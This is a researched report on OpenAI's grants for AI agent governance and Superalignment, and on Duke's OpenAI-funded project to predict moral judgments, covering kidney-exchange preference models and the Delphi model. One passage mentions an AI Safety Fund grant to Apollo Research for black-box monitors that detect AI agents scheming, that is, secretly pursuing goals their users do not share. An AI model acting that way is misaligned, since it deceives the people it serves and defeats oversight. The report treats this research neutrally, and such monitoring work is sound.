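OpenAI's nonprofit is unlikely to have paid for agent grants and reported them under the Superalignment name, although the merged description raises that possibility. Its 2024 return lists 14 Superalignment grants, from $102,000 for the University of Michigan to $950,000 each for Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. Even the smallest is above the agent call's ceiling. An agent grant could be part of a larger sum if the nonprofit combined several awards, but it seems to have listed each grant separately, since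 Michigan appears twice, with $102,000 and $170,000.

### Superalignment winners missing from the tax return

Recipients of the larger programme are fairly easy to find, partly because they advertise their success. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) gives an acceptance rate below 2% for the Superalignment grants. The tax return lists 14 grants and Oxford's makes at least 15, so OpenAI would have received more than 750 applications if that rate is right. However, Oxford won a grant and has a reason to stress how selective the programme was. No acceptance rate or number of applicants has come to light for the agent call.

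Oxford's grant also shows that a real award can be missing from the nonprofit's accounts. OpenAI's nonprofit reported no grants to foreign organisations in 2024, so Oxford's money must have come from another source or in another year. It might have come from one of OpenAI's companies or from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, whom the University of Oxford names as OpenAI's partner in the programme.

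Across the whole programme, the 14 grants come to $4,927,000, about half of the $10 million OpenAI had promised. Other foreign winners, payments in other years and Schmidt's share may account for the rest, or OpenAI may not have spent the full amount. Some of the money could also have gone to the one-year, $150,000 fellowships that OpenAI offered graduate students, according to Tom's Guide.

If the return can omit about half of a well-publicised programme, its omission of the much smaller agent grants is weak evidence that OpenAI never made them.

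### Evidence that OpenAI made awards

The only direct evidence of awards is a remark by Yonadav Shavit, the white paper's lead author. In a talk to OpenAI's community forum, he said the company did not know the answers to the paper's questions and needed help from other people. He added that a colleague named Rosie had led a grants programme in which OpenAI "allocated a whole bunch of large grants" for research on those questions.

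Shavit was in a good position to know, because he had worked on the paper in OpenAI's policy research team. The purpose he described matches the agent call, and his wording implies that OpenAI had chosen several recipients. The programme therefore very likely made awards.

But he mentioned the grants only in passing and didn't say how many there were, what they totalled or who received them. "Large" is an odd description of grants capped at $100,000, the minimum for OpenAI's other new programme. He may have been speaking loosely, or OpenAI may have exceeded its published limit for some projects. It is also unclear from "allocated" whether OpenAI had paid the money.

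OpenAI posted the talk on 26 April 2024, eleven weeks after the planned notification date. Shavit said that he and his colleagues looked forward to seeing results as they started to come in. Results would not normally have been due yet, since even a three-month project that began on 9 February would have had two weeks left. No later OpenAI statement describing the results has been found.

OpenAI did not specifically mention the agent grants in the summary of achievements in its nonprofit's 2024 return. It mentioned support for AI safety research in general terms, then listed achievements of its for-profit companies. These included early work on the video generator Sora, a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and two papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In the previous year's return, OpenAI gave a total for the grants and credits that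 its companies provided. The 2024 summary has no such total, although most payments to the agent call's winners should have been made that year.

### The search for recipients and their work

A published work can be traced to the agent call only if a source names this programme. A general acknowledgement of an OpenAI grant or API credits is not enough, because OpenAI has funded AI research in several ways and also gives API credits outside this programme.

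The rule can exclude papers that the programme funded. A recipient whose award included credits might mention only the credits, or might shorten the programme's name to "OpenAI". A looser rule would be worse, because it would attribute papers to the programme that other sources funded.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* could easily be mistaken for a result of the agent call. It appeared in July 2024, when most of the agent projects should have been under way, on a similar subject and with OpenAI funding. However, the funding acknowledged by one author, identified by the initials RS, was "an OpenAI Superalignment grant". RS also thanks Stanford Data Science, which is consistent with the $524,000 Superalignment grant to Stanford that the nonprofit listed that year.

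Three searches of the acknowledgements in research preprints and four wider web searches found no named recipient of the agent call and no output traced to it. Neither Shavit's talk nor the nonprofit's 2024 return includes a recipient's name that can be tied to the call. The searches did not cover researchers' CVs or include a paper-by-paper check of work on agents, so they could have missed an acknowledgement.

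Finding nothing is more informative if the awards were likely to produce visible results. If OpenAI made ten awards, and each had a 50% chance of leading to a public work that named the programme and that a search would find, the chance of finding nothing would be about one in a thousand (0.5^10). If each award had only a 10% chance, it would be about 35% (0.9^10). Both figures assume that the awards were independent. That assumption would fail if, for instance, OpenAI had asked all recipients to use a different name for the programme, because searches for the original name would then miss all their work.

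The programme therefore probably did not lead to many papers clearly labelled as funded by it. It could easily have led to several unlabelled papers, or to reports that only OpenAI has read. Small grants attract less publicity. A university that announces a Superalignment award may not announce a $20,000 grant for a three-month study, and an independent researcher has no press office. Some projects may have failed, or led to blog posts and software that do not mention a funder.

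Delay is a less convincing explanation. Even if the longest project had started six months late, it would have ended in April 2025, a year and a half before October 2026. AI researchers usually post their papers online before publication, so slow journals are unlikely to explain the gap. Nobody can use public sources to judge whether the programme answered any of its questions, but the missing record does not show that OpenAI made no grants or that no work came of them.

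### The white paper's influence on another funder

In December 2024, about a year after OpenAI opened the agent call, the AI Safety Fund invited proposals on several of the same problems. Its call, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), offered up to $500,000, five times the maximum OpenAI agent grant, for projects of up to a year. It accepted applications from academics, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission.

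Many of the fund's interests would have fit OpenAI's call. The fund sought cryptographic methods for giving agents lasting identities, ways to detect tampering with those identities, and tests of how agents respond to unfamiliar situations. It also asked how AI systems could help people oversee other AI systems. Under agent governance infrastructure, it listed two works as relevant literature, OpenAI's white paper and a work by Alan Chan and colleagues on IDs for AI systems.

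This is modest evidence of influence, because it shows that the people who wrote the new call thought applicants should know the white paper, but not that they took their questions from it. The AI Safety Fund does not mention OpenAI's agent grants or anyone who received one. Its reading lists contain only a few works each, so the absence of a paper by a grantee is only weak evidence that the grants had no influence.

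In 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million to Meridian Prime, the organisation named on this fund's call, and listed the purpose as "AI Safety Fund". Some of OpenAI's money may therefore have reached research on agents separately from OpenAI's own call.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names some of the projects the fund later supported. The Forum, an industry group that OpenAI helped to found, reports that 11 recipients had received more than $5 million in total. The recipients came from several calls, including ones on biological and computer security, so only part of the money was for agents. One recipient, Apollo Research, was to build monitors that detect AI agents "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals their users do not share. The monitors would be "black box", working without access to the inside of the model.

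Apollo's project has not been traced to the agent call, although it closely matches the call's questions about automatic monitoring and OpenAI had given money to the fund that paid for it. The fund had other donors, describes itself as independent of them, and chose its recipients through a later competition.

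## The Duke award: purpose, people and conflicting records

Nobody has publicly identified a winner of the agent call, but the researchers behind the Duke award are known. The principal investigator is Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher. Duke University's profile page, *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong*, lists him as the Chauncey Stillman Distinguished Professor of Practical Ethics. His co-investigator is Jana Schaich Borg of Duke's Social Science Research Institute, who describes herself as an expert in social cognition, empathy and moral AI. They run the project in the Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab (MADLAB), where philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists, economists and neuroscientists work together.

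### What the project is meant to do

According to a Duke press release quoted by the technology news site eWeek, the team aimed to develop algorithms that predict people's moral judgments in medicine, law and business when "morally relevant features" conflict.

The kidney patients described earlier, one younger and one who has waited longer, are an example from medicine. In law, a judge setting bail might have to weigh a serious charge against the fact that the defendant looks after two small children. In business, a manager with one promotion to give might have to choose between the employee with the better results and the one with longer service.

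The researchers also want to use such forecasts. In *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, slides on the US National Academies website, Schaich Borg describes a "moral GPS" that her group is developing. People would train and correct a model of their own moral views when they are calm and have time to think. Later, when they have to make a decision while tired or upset, the model would show them what they would probably think right if they were rested. It would also flag decisions that conflict with the views they had said they wanted to follow.

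Schaich Borg writes that the group has applied this approach to kidney allocation and is extending it to other scarce medical resources and to job applications and promotions. These examples cover medicine and business but not law. She credits OpenAI and three other funders with supporting "this work" but does not say which funder supported which part, so the slides do not show whether OpenAI's money pays for the moral GPS. The aim stated in the press release is limited to prediction.

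### Earlier grants for the same research

The group worked on moral AI for years before OpenAI funded any of it. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence*, the team began exploring ways to program human morality into computers in 2015, using kidney exchanges as a test case.

One early funder was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Future of Life Institute's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* records that it recommended a grant of $200,000. The primary investigator was Vincent Conitzer, then at Duke, who has written a book on moral AI with Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg. According to the project summary, some AI systems already choose actions by their consequences, but people also care about things such as promises, privacy rights,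 family roles and motives. The summary calls these "morally relevant features", the same phrase that Duke later used for the OpenAI project.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation then gave $205,147 for a project that Schaich Borg directed from July 2018 to August 2020. The team planned to study how ignorance, bias and fatigue distort moral judgments, and to measure how much judgments vary within and between groups. It also wanted to combine individual and group judgments to guide social choices, and to learn how to present the results so that decision-makers would accept the guidance. According to the foundation's summary, such algorithms "cannot replace human moral judgment". The moral GPS continues this work, since it is meant to protect people from decisions they make when tired or upset.

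OpenAI's $1 million is about two and a half times the two earlier grants combined. It let an existing team expand the work it was already doing, and perhaps move beyond medicine. A paper from this group on predicting moral judgments is therefore not evidence of OpenAI funding, even if its subject matches the award exactly. Sinnott-Armstrong also had other sponsors while the award was running. Duke University lists him as principal investigator of two other projects that began in 2024, one on tests of consciousness and one on empathy and political division. The Templeton foundation is funding the second.

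### Five records of one award

Public records of the award disagree about who paid, how much and until when.

| Record | Payer | Amount | Period | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke University's register of grants | OpenAI LP | None given | 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2026 | "Making Moral AI" |
| OpenAI's tax return for 2022 | The nonprofit | $333,333 | Calendar year 2022 | "Research Support" |
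| OpenAI's tax return for 2023 | The nonprofit | $333,333 | Calendar year 2023 | "Research AI Morality" |
| OpenAI's tax return for 2024 | The nonprofit | No grant to Duke | Calendar year 2024 | None |
| TechCrunch's article of November 2024 | OpenAI | $1 million | Three years, ending in 2025 | "Making moral AI" |

TechCrunch took the $1 million from the press release but did not give a source for the 2025 end date.

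### Two payments and a missing third

The 2023 payment is the one reporters noticed, and its label leaves little doubt about its purpose. The purpose of the 2022 payment is less clear. In that year's return, OpenAI said it had partnered with Duke and other organisations to sponsor "additional AI impact studies". Its only example was research on how language models might affect the economy, so the money could in principle have paid for a different project at Duke.

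The dates and the sum make that unlikely. Duke's register lists July 2022 as the start of the moral AI project, and OpenAI's nonprofit reported identical payments to Duke for 2022 and 2023, each a third of $1 million. The nonprofit's grants for 2021 totalled just $75,000, so there is no sign of an earlier instalment. The Duke payment made up 92% of its grants in 2022, and the only other recipient that year was an arts company that received $30,000.

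The matching sums are weaker evidence because OpenAI's nonprofit also gave $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, in both 2023 and 2024, each time for "Research to ensure AI Safety". But those payments suggest that the nonprofit tends to split a $1 million grant into equal annual parts, and the Duke payments fit that pattern. The returns thus confirm $333,333 for research on AI morality, and very probably $666,666.

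On that pattern, Duke should have received its last third in 2024. But Duke is not among that year's recipients, and their grants add up to the full total.

OpenAI may have paid late, in 2025. One of its companies may have paid instead, or Duke may never have received the money. No document confirms any of these explanations, and ProPublica's database of the nonprofit's returns runs only to 2024. If the 2025 return lists about $333,000 for Duke, late payment will be the obvious explanation. If Duke is missing again, it will look more likely that one of the companies paid, or that OpenAI paid only two thirds of the announced sum.

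### OpenAI LP and the extra year

Duke may have named OpenAI LP because the partnership signed the grant agreement while the nonprofit sent the money. In 2022, the group raised capital and hired staff through OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that limited what its investors could earn. Both bodies may also have paid, with OpenAI LP covering the third of the award that the nonprofit did not report. Or a Duke administrator may have entered the wrong OpenAI entity.

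All of this is inference. At the end of 2022, the nonprofit was waiting for $1.08 million from an affiliate, but it did not name the affiliate or give a reason, so the sum cannot be connected with Duke.

The end dates are easier to reconcile. Three years from 1 July 2022 is 30 June 2025, which fits TechCrunch's account, and Duke's end date is exactly one year later. The most likely reason is a no-cost extension, in which a funder lets researchers spend the same money over a longer period. These extensions are common in university research because hiring and data collection often take longer than planned. An old copy of Duke's page with a 2025 end date would confirm this, but none has been found. Duke may instead have recorded four years from the start, and "three-year" in the press release may have described only the payment schedule.

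An extension might also explain the missing instalment, because a funder that has given a team another year has less reason to send the last payment on the original date. This explanation is appealing because it would account for two of the discrepancies, but it is still a guess.

If the total stayed at $1 million, the extra year would have lowered the average from about $333,000 a year to $250,000. Even $250,000 is more than two and a half times what the Templeton grant provided per year. Whichever end date is correct, the award ended before October 2026.

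### Errors in the press accounts

The most misleading error is heise online's report that OpenAI was "funding a professorship" with the $1 million, and that the professorship would focus on moral AI. Duke classes the award as a research grant, and Sinnott-Armstrong's chair is named after Chauncey Stillman, not OpenAI. TechCrunch had described a grant "to Duke professors", which heise probably misread. Funding a professorship means paying for a person's post, sometimes permanently, whereas this award paid for one project with an end date.

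In the same article, heise wrote that OpenAI had commissioned the research and that Duke was doing it "on behalf of" the company. Those words suggest contract work, where the customer decides what it wants and often owns the results, but both Duke and OpenAI call the money a grant. The agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much say OpenAI had. Nothing in the records shows that the company ordered particular findings.

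Other mistakes are smaller. TechCrunch gave the project's title as "Research AI Morality", but those words come from the tax form's column for a grant's purpose. The title is "Making Moral AI". AI News presented the award as new when almost 30 of its original 36 months had passed. A reader of that article would have expected the first results in 2026 or later and would not have thought to look for papers from 2023.

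Duke's announcement seems to have attracted little attention. The press release must have existed by the time OpenAI's spokesperson pointed TechCrunch to it. According to heise, it also covered a comparison of the moral side of AI use in China and the United States. No copy has been found, so the date Duke first announced the award is unknown.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's refusal to comment

When TechCrunch asked Sinnott-Armstrong about the project in November 2024, he replied by email that he "will not be able to talk" about it. TechCrunch did not report a reason. Heise online reported that he was "not allowed" to talk about his work, which implies that somebody had forbidden it, but the reply TechCrunch quoted does not establish that.

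A confidentiality clause is one possible reason. OpenAI's nonprofit stated in its 2024 return that it may require a written agreement and periodic reports on how the grantee uses the money, depending on the grantee and the type and size of the grant. A grant as large as Duke's could well have come with such an agreement, and these agreements sometimes restrict publicity. But researchers also decline interviews for ordinary reasons, for example because a paper is still under review or they don't want to discuss unfinished results.

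Schaich Borg's publicly downloadable slides are evidence against a complete ban on discussing the work. In them, she named OpenAI first among her funders and described the group's approach. The slides are undated but cite research from 2024, so she finished them that year or later. It is unclear whether that was before or after Sinnott-Armstrong, her co-investigator, refused to discuss the work. If it was before, OpenAI had no general objection to the researchers discussing it, at least until then. If it was after, whatever kept him from talking did not stop her.

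Researchers can disclose a project's funder and general approach while keeping its findings confidential. Schaich Borg presented no study figures in the slides she tied specifically to OpenAI's money, and she did not discuss the award's terms. Neither investigator is known to have since explained the refusal.

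## How a model learns to predict moral judgments

The Duke group's models learn from people's choices between pairs of cases. Economists use closely related methods to predict which cars or breakfast cereals shoppers will buy.

### Turning choices into scores

Researchers start with a list of morally relevant features, which they can draw up themselves or by asking the public. For kidney patients, the list might include age and number of dependents. A model cannot learn the influence of a feature missing from the list, so choosing the features already settles part of the moral question.

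In the next step, preference elicitation, people choose between two invented patients at a time. Few people could give a number for how much a patient's age matters compared with having children. Choosing between two patients forces them to weigh such features against each other, and a long series of choices shows roughly how they do it.

To turn the choices into numbers, researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every patient has a score, u, and the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to choose one patient over the other:

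P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Here, exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point raises it to about 0.73, and a lead of three points to about 0.95.

The score is often a weighted sum of the features. Suppose researchers have arrived at this invented formula:

u = 0.05 × (80 − age) + 0.3 × dependants

One dependant then adds as much to a patient's score as being six years younger. Patient A is 35 and has no dependants, so A scores 0.05 × 45 = 2.25. Patient B is 55 and has two, so B scores 1.25 + 0.6 = 1.85. A's score is 0.40 higher, so the model predicts that people will choose A with a probability of about 0.60.

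That figure could describe 100 people who all waver between the patients, or 60 who are sure about A and 40 who are sure about B. Someone who always puts patients with dependants first would choose B every time, but the model gives B only a 40% chance. A model fitted to her answers alone would predict her choices better. If it gave each dependant 2 points instead of 0.3, B's chance would rise to about 95%.

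Even then, the formula would get some of her choices wrong. A 75-year-old with one dependant would score 2.25 and a 30-year-old with none would score 2.5, so the formula would favour the younger patient, but she would pick the older one. The formula would reproduce her rule only if the weight on dependants were so large that no difference in age could outweigh it.

A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. These weights usually don't fit the choices exactly. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 100 people compare each pair of three patients. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, while b beats c 58 times. The best-fitting scores predict 64, 71 and 59 wins. They can't match all three results because any two of the gaps between the scores determine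 the third.

Because a model can fit old answers well and still predict new ones badly, researchers hold back some pairs, fit the model to the rest, and count how many of the held-back choices it predicts correctly. Guessing gets about half of them right. Disagreement between people limits how much better a model can do. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can be right about at most 60% of them. An accuracy of 75% may therefore be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much people disagree.

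A hospital also needs one decision rather than a separate forecast for each member of the public. Researchers can pool everyone's answers and fit a single model, or build a model of each person and let the models vote. The choice of method can change the decision. Suppose two people favour A by half a point each and a third favours B by three points. Averaging their scores favours B, but a vote favours A by two to one. Someone has to decide whether strong preferences should count for more, since that can't be determined from the survey answers.

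### The kidney-exchange study

At an AI conference in 2018, Freedman and colleagues presented the study that started this approach at Duke, and they published a longer version in a journal in 2020. They ran the experiments between autumn 2016 and summer 2017.

Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, these pairs swap donors so that each patient receives a compatible kidney. Algorithms search for the best set of swaps, and committees often set the priorities among patients, with little explanation. Freedman and colleagues wanted to derive the priorities from public judgments instead.

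The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which features a kidney policy "morally ought" to consider and which it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as a feature that should count, health-related behaviour such as drinking 53 times, and general health 44 times. Dependants came fourth with 18 mentions, and the researchers left that feature out. Their instructions had used age as an example, which they admit probably inflated its lead.

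The researchers then used the three remaining features to create eight imaginary patients. They showed all 28 possible pairs to another 289 people, which produced 8,092 choices. The table shows how often people chose each patient and the score the researchers calculated.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | No major problems | 94.0% | 1.000 |
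| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | No major problems | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

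Each score equals exp(u), so a patient's chance of winning is their score divided by the sum of both patients' scores. The top patient should beat the runner-up about 81% of the time, because 1 / (1 + 0.236) is about 0.81.

The researchers estimated each patient's score separately, but also fitted a version with one fixed weight per feature, as in the invented formula. The published results for this second version seem to reverse the order of three neighbouring pairs of patients, almost certainly because of a labelling error. With fixed weights, the score of a young patient with two drawbacks must equal the product of the scores of the young patients with one drawback each, and the printed numbers satisfy this only if the three pairs are swapped back. After that correction, both versions rank the patients identically and give similar scores. A simple weighted sum therefore described the pooled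 choices well, though Freedman and colleagues did not report testing it on unseen pairs.

The matching algorithm then used the scores, but only to break ties. It first found the largest number of patients who could receive a kidney, then chose the solution with the highest total score among those that helped that many patients. Two low-scoring patients would always take precedence over one high-scoring patient, because the survey had no questions about trading one life against several.

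In computer simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard and the adapted algorithm each matched about 62% of the pairs. The standard algorithm treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the adapted one matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. Nearly all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. Other pairs usually found a match under either algorithm.

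When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results barely changed, so a plain ranking would probably have been enough to break ties among the eight kinds of patient. Precise scores would matter more if an algorithm had to weigh one popular patient against two unpopular ones, a comparison the researchers deliberately avoided.

The researchers did not recommend their weights for real use. They wrote that a working system would need finer distinctions than 30 or 70 years old, and the views of patients, donors and surgeons as well as online volunteers. Some answers may also have been hasty. The fastest participant finished the second survey in a minute and a half, or about three seconds per choice.

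OpenAI did not fund this study. The 2018 version lists funding from the Future of Life Institute and the US National Science Foundation. The 2020 version adds the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a Duke programme and a Google award to one author.

### When people disagree

Most participants preferred the young, healthy, light drinker to every other patient, but some did not, and the adapted algorithm never acted on their preference because it used a single set of scores. Rachel Freedman, by then at the University of California, Berkeley, used the same survey answers to address this problem in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020). Freedman replaced the single set of weights with a statistical distribution that describes how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary from person to person.

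Whenever a new pair joins the simulated exchange, her algorithm draws a random set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. Common views therefore come up more often than rare ones. The weights do not represent that donor's own views.

To compare the methods, Freedman ranked each recipient from first to eighth using the randomly drawn weights. The median of the average ranks was 3.24 with her method, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 when the algorithm ignored patients' features. All three methods matched about 62% of patients.

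Part of that improvement comes from the test itself, which uses the same random weights that her algorithm was designed to satisfy. A drawback that average ranks don't show is that two patients with identical features may fare differently because the algorithm drew different weights for their potential donors. Some people would call that a fair lottery between moral views, and others arbitrary. Freedman thanks the Duke team for the survey data but names no funder in the paper.

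### From what people judge to what is right

The main objection to all these methods is that an accurate forecast of people's judgments cannot establish what is right. Participants in the kidney study held heavy drinking against patients more than a history of skin cancer. Whether a hospital should do the same depends on questions that a count of answers can't settle, such as how far people are to blame for an addiction. Anyone who uses the count to allocate kidneys also assumes that the majority's judgment should decide.

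That premise is hardest to accept when the judgments are prejudiced. Freedman and colleagues left race out of their patient descriptions, partly because most participants did not consider it an acceptable reason for priority. This keeps the model from using race directly, but they acknowledge that subtler biases may remain. For example, if an illness is more common in one racial group, a penalty for the illness affects that group more.

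A public experiment soon showed how easily people can mistake a prediction of moral judgments for a ruling on what is right. On 14 October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, launched a website called Ask Delphi, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). Visitors could describe almost any situation and receive a moral judgment such as "It's bad".

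Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe Delphi, the model behind the site, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They trained a large language model on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, made by paid online workers, rather than using a short list of features. On unseen examples from this data, Delphi gave the expected judgment 92.8% of the time. It could also take context into account, judging that killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save a child was acceptable, and killing one to please a child was wrong.

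Visitors soon found worse answers. Delphi rated genocide as acceptable "if it creates jobs". It rated practising the drums as fine at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, and gave a negative answer only at $15 billion. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, has an entry on reports that Delphi gave racially biased answers.

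Delphi could score highly on unseen examples and still endorse genocide. Those examples came from the same collection as its training data, so the score measured how well Delphi handled similar cases. The public typed in things that few of the paid workers would have judged. The kidney models avoid this risk because they accept only a few fixed features, but they can't respond to any others.

### The dispute over Delphi

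*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes the main objection to Delphi, which is that by making predictions, "Delphi offers a prescriptive moral judgment for any input situation", meaning a judgment about how people should act. It also warns researchers against assuming a future in which machines must make moral decisions without people.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that they were only describing common opinion. They pointed out that the World Values Survey has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981, and that its organisers do not endorse the answers they publish. Jiang and colleagues would need additional arguments to claim that everyone should follow the majority, and they did not make any.

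The comparison fits the research better than the website. A survey shows who answered and how they were divided, but visitors to Delphi saw only a verdict. The institute seems to have recognised the problem. It added a disclaimer within days and later, Carnegie Council reports, three boxes that visitors had to tick before asking anything. It also changed the site's wording from "Delphi says" to "Delphi speculates".

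The researchers also tested Delphi for prejudice by pairing 38 human rights with 213 social groups. Delphi failed to recognise a right in 1.3% of cases overall, but in about 6% of those involving social and economic status, such as being poor or homeless. The team then paid people to check and correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions that visitors had asked, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Retraining with these corrections cut the overall failure rate to about 0.7%.

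To identify the model's errors as bias, Jiang and colleagues needed a standard that did not come from the judgments it was predicting, and they chose human rights. They drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's moral judgments. By 1971 he argued that moral theory must also work from general principles of justice, which can overrule a common opinion.

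The project continued in this more cautious form. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi as a system for predicting the judgments of US participants, who it notes were mainly educated and white. It recommends combining learned judgments with explicit principles. The paper reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, matched the expected judgments 79.5% of the time, much less often than Delphi did. But Delphi had trained on about 1.4 million examples from the same collection as those judgments, so the result does not show that Delphi understood morality better.

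### Ignorance, confusion and partiality

Before Delphi appeared, the Duke researchers already had an answer to the main objection, that a model only reproduces public opinion. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's summary of their earlier project, computers "can avoid ignorance, confusion, and partiality". A model could therefore leave out some of the mistakes people make.

How convincing this is depends on the mistake. *Ignorance* is the easiest to correct, because answers can be checked against facts. A participant may penalise patients whose skin cancer is in remission because she overestimates how likely it is to return. Researchers can tell her the real prognosis and ask again. Freedman and colleagues likewise wanted whoever sets the priorities to have expert advice on this point. But if nobody corrects the participants, the model learns their false beliefs along with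 their values.

*Confusion* covers slips and inconsistency, and a model does help with these. Suppose a tired person picks the patient she doesn't prefer one time in five, at random. Over 100 similar choices, she will still pick the one she prefers about 80 times, so the fitted weights will favor the kind of patient she prefers. The model will then apply those weights the same way every time. This works only if she has a stable preference. In work published since OpenAI's award began, the Duke group has examined how stable such preferences are.

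*Partiality* is harder. Leaving names and family ties out of the descriptions stops people from favouring their friends. But a prejudice that most participants share shifts their answers in the same direction, so asking more people only measures it more precisely. Letting the public choose the features helps only with biases that people reject once they think about them, as many do with racial bias.

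Someone also has to decide which influences count as biases. Participants strongly preferred patients aged 30 to patients aged 70. One person may see this as age discrimination, and another as fair concern for people who have lived fewer years. Both readings fit the survey data, which measure only how strong the preference is.

The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. It addresses errors that people would want to correct in themselves, but not the possibility that a careful judgment is still wrong.

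The moral GPS has a more modest aim, because it checks people's decisions against their own calm judgment, not against the truth about morality. Schaich Borg says in her slides that her group is committed to interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, instead of "black box" ones. A user could then see that her model gives heavy drinkers a low priority and change that weight if she disagrees, which Delphi's visitors couldn't do. But if her calm judgment includes a prejudice she sees nothing wrong with, the moral GPS will keep recommending decisions that reflect it.

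## What the Duke group found, and which results name OpenAI's money

A moral GPS can hold people to their calm judgment only if that judgment stays steady long enough for a model to learn it. Since OpenAI's award began, the Duke group has tested whether it does, mostly by asking people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients. In three of the resulting papers, the researchers thank OpenAI for financial support. All three give reasons to think that moral judgments are harder to predict than earlier researchers assumed.

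### Twenty people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States online between January and July 2024. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should count, chose one patient from each of three pairs, and talked through their reasons. The researchers built the first pair around two features that the participant had called relevant, each favouring a different patient. The second and third pairs were the same for everyone.

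Ten of the 20 participants reasoned in ways that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. They ignored a feature until it crossed some threshold, or gave it more weight over one part of its range than another. One participant thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent, and so cared only whether a patient had any dependants, whereas a weighted sum adds as much for the second dependant as for the first. Others took waiting time seriously only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

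The importance of one feature could also depend on another. Two participants said that a patient's children should count only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were.

When the features favoured different patients, eight participants let a single feature decide and four added up points for each patient. In one pair, patient A had a dependant and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependants and would gain 20. One participant found the choice very hard and chose patient B for the extra years. Another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and picked the patient who had waited longer.

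Four people changed their opinions during the interview. One of them had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then started using them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said that more information might change their minds. An interviewer who keeps asking for reasons may cause such changes. This makes it harder to record the views people already hold, but it helps to find out what they think after reflection, which the moral GPS needs.

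Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 urged caution, so at least ten held both views. One participant liked the idea of a computer doing "the cold math" because they would feel less guilt. Another worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently.

The researchers recruited too few people to estimate how common each way of reasoning is among the public. They also could not check whether the reasons people gave had produced their choices. When shown five descriptions of ways to decide, many participants said weighing the features best matched their own method, but they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more. Some confused the way they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

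### The same question on ten days

Surveys usually ask each moral question once and assume people would give the same answer a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked 30 people in one experiment and 82 in another to make 60 choices between kidney patients on each of ten days over two weeks.

Participants saw six of the pairs every day, and twice a day in the second experiment. The researchers changed the order of the patients and features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. Three of the six pairs had an obvious answer, and the other three were meant to divide people. The analysis covers participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

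Stability here means the share of repeats in which a participant chose the patient they favored overall. Someone who picks the same patient in eight of ten repeats is 80% stable, and the lowest possible figure is 50%. The table shows the three divisive pairs from the second experiment.

| Patient A | Patient B | Chose A | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 25 years, 2 elderly dependants, 5 years waiting, can work 10 hours a week, normal weight | Gains 20 years, 1 elderly dependant, 7 years waiting, can work 30 hours, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
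| Gains 10 years, 1 elderly dependant, 5 years waiting, can work 20 hours, underweight | Gains 20 years, no elderly dependants, 3 years waiting, can work 40 hours, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |
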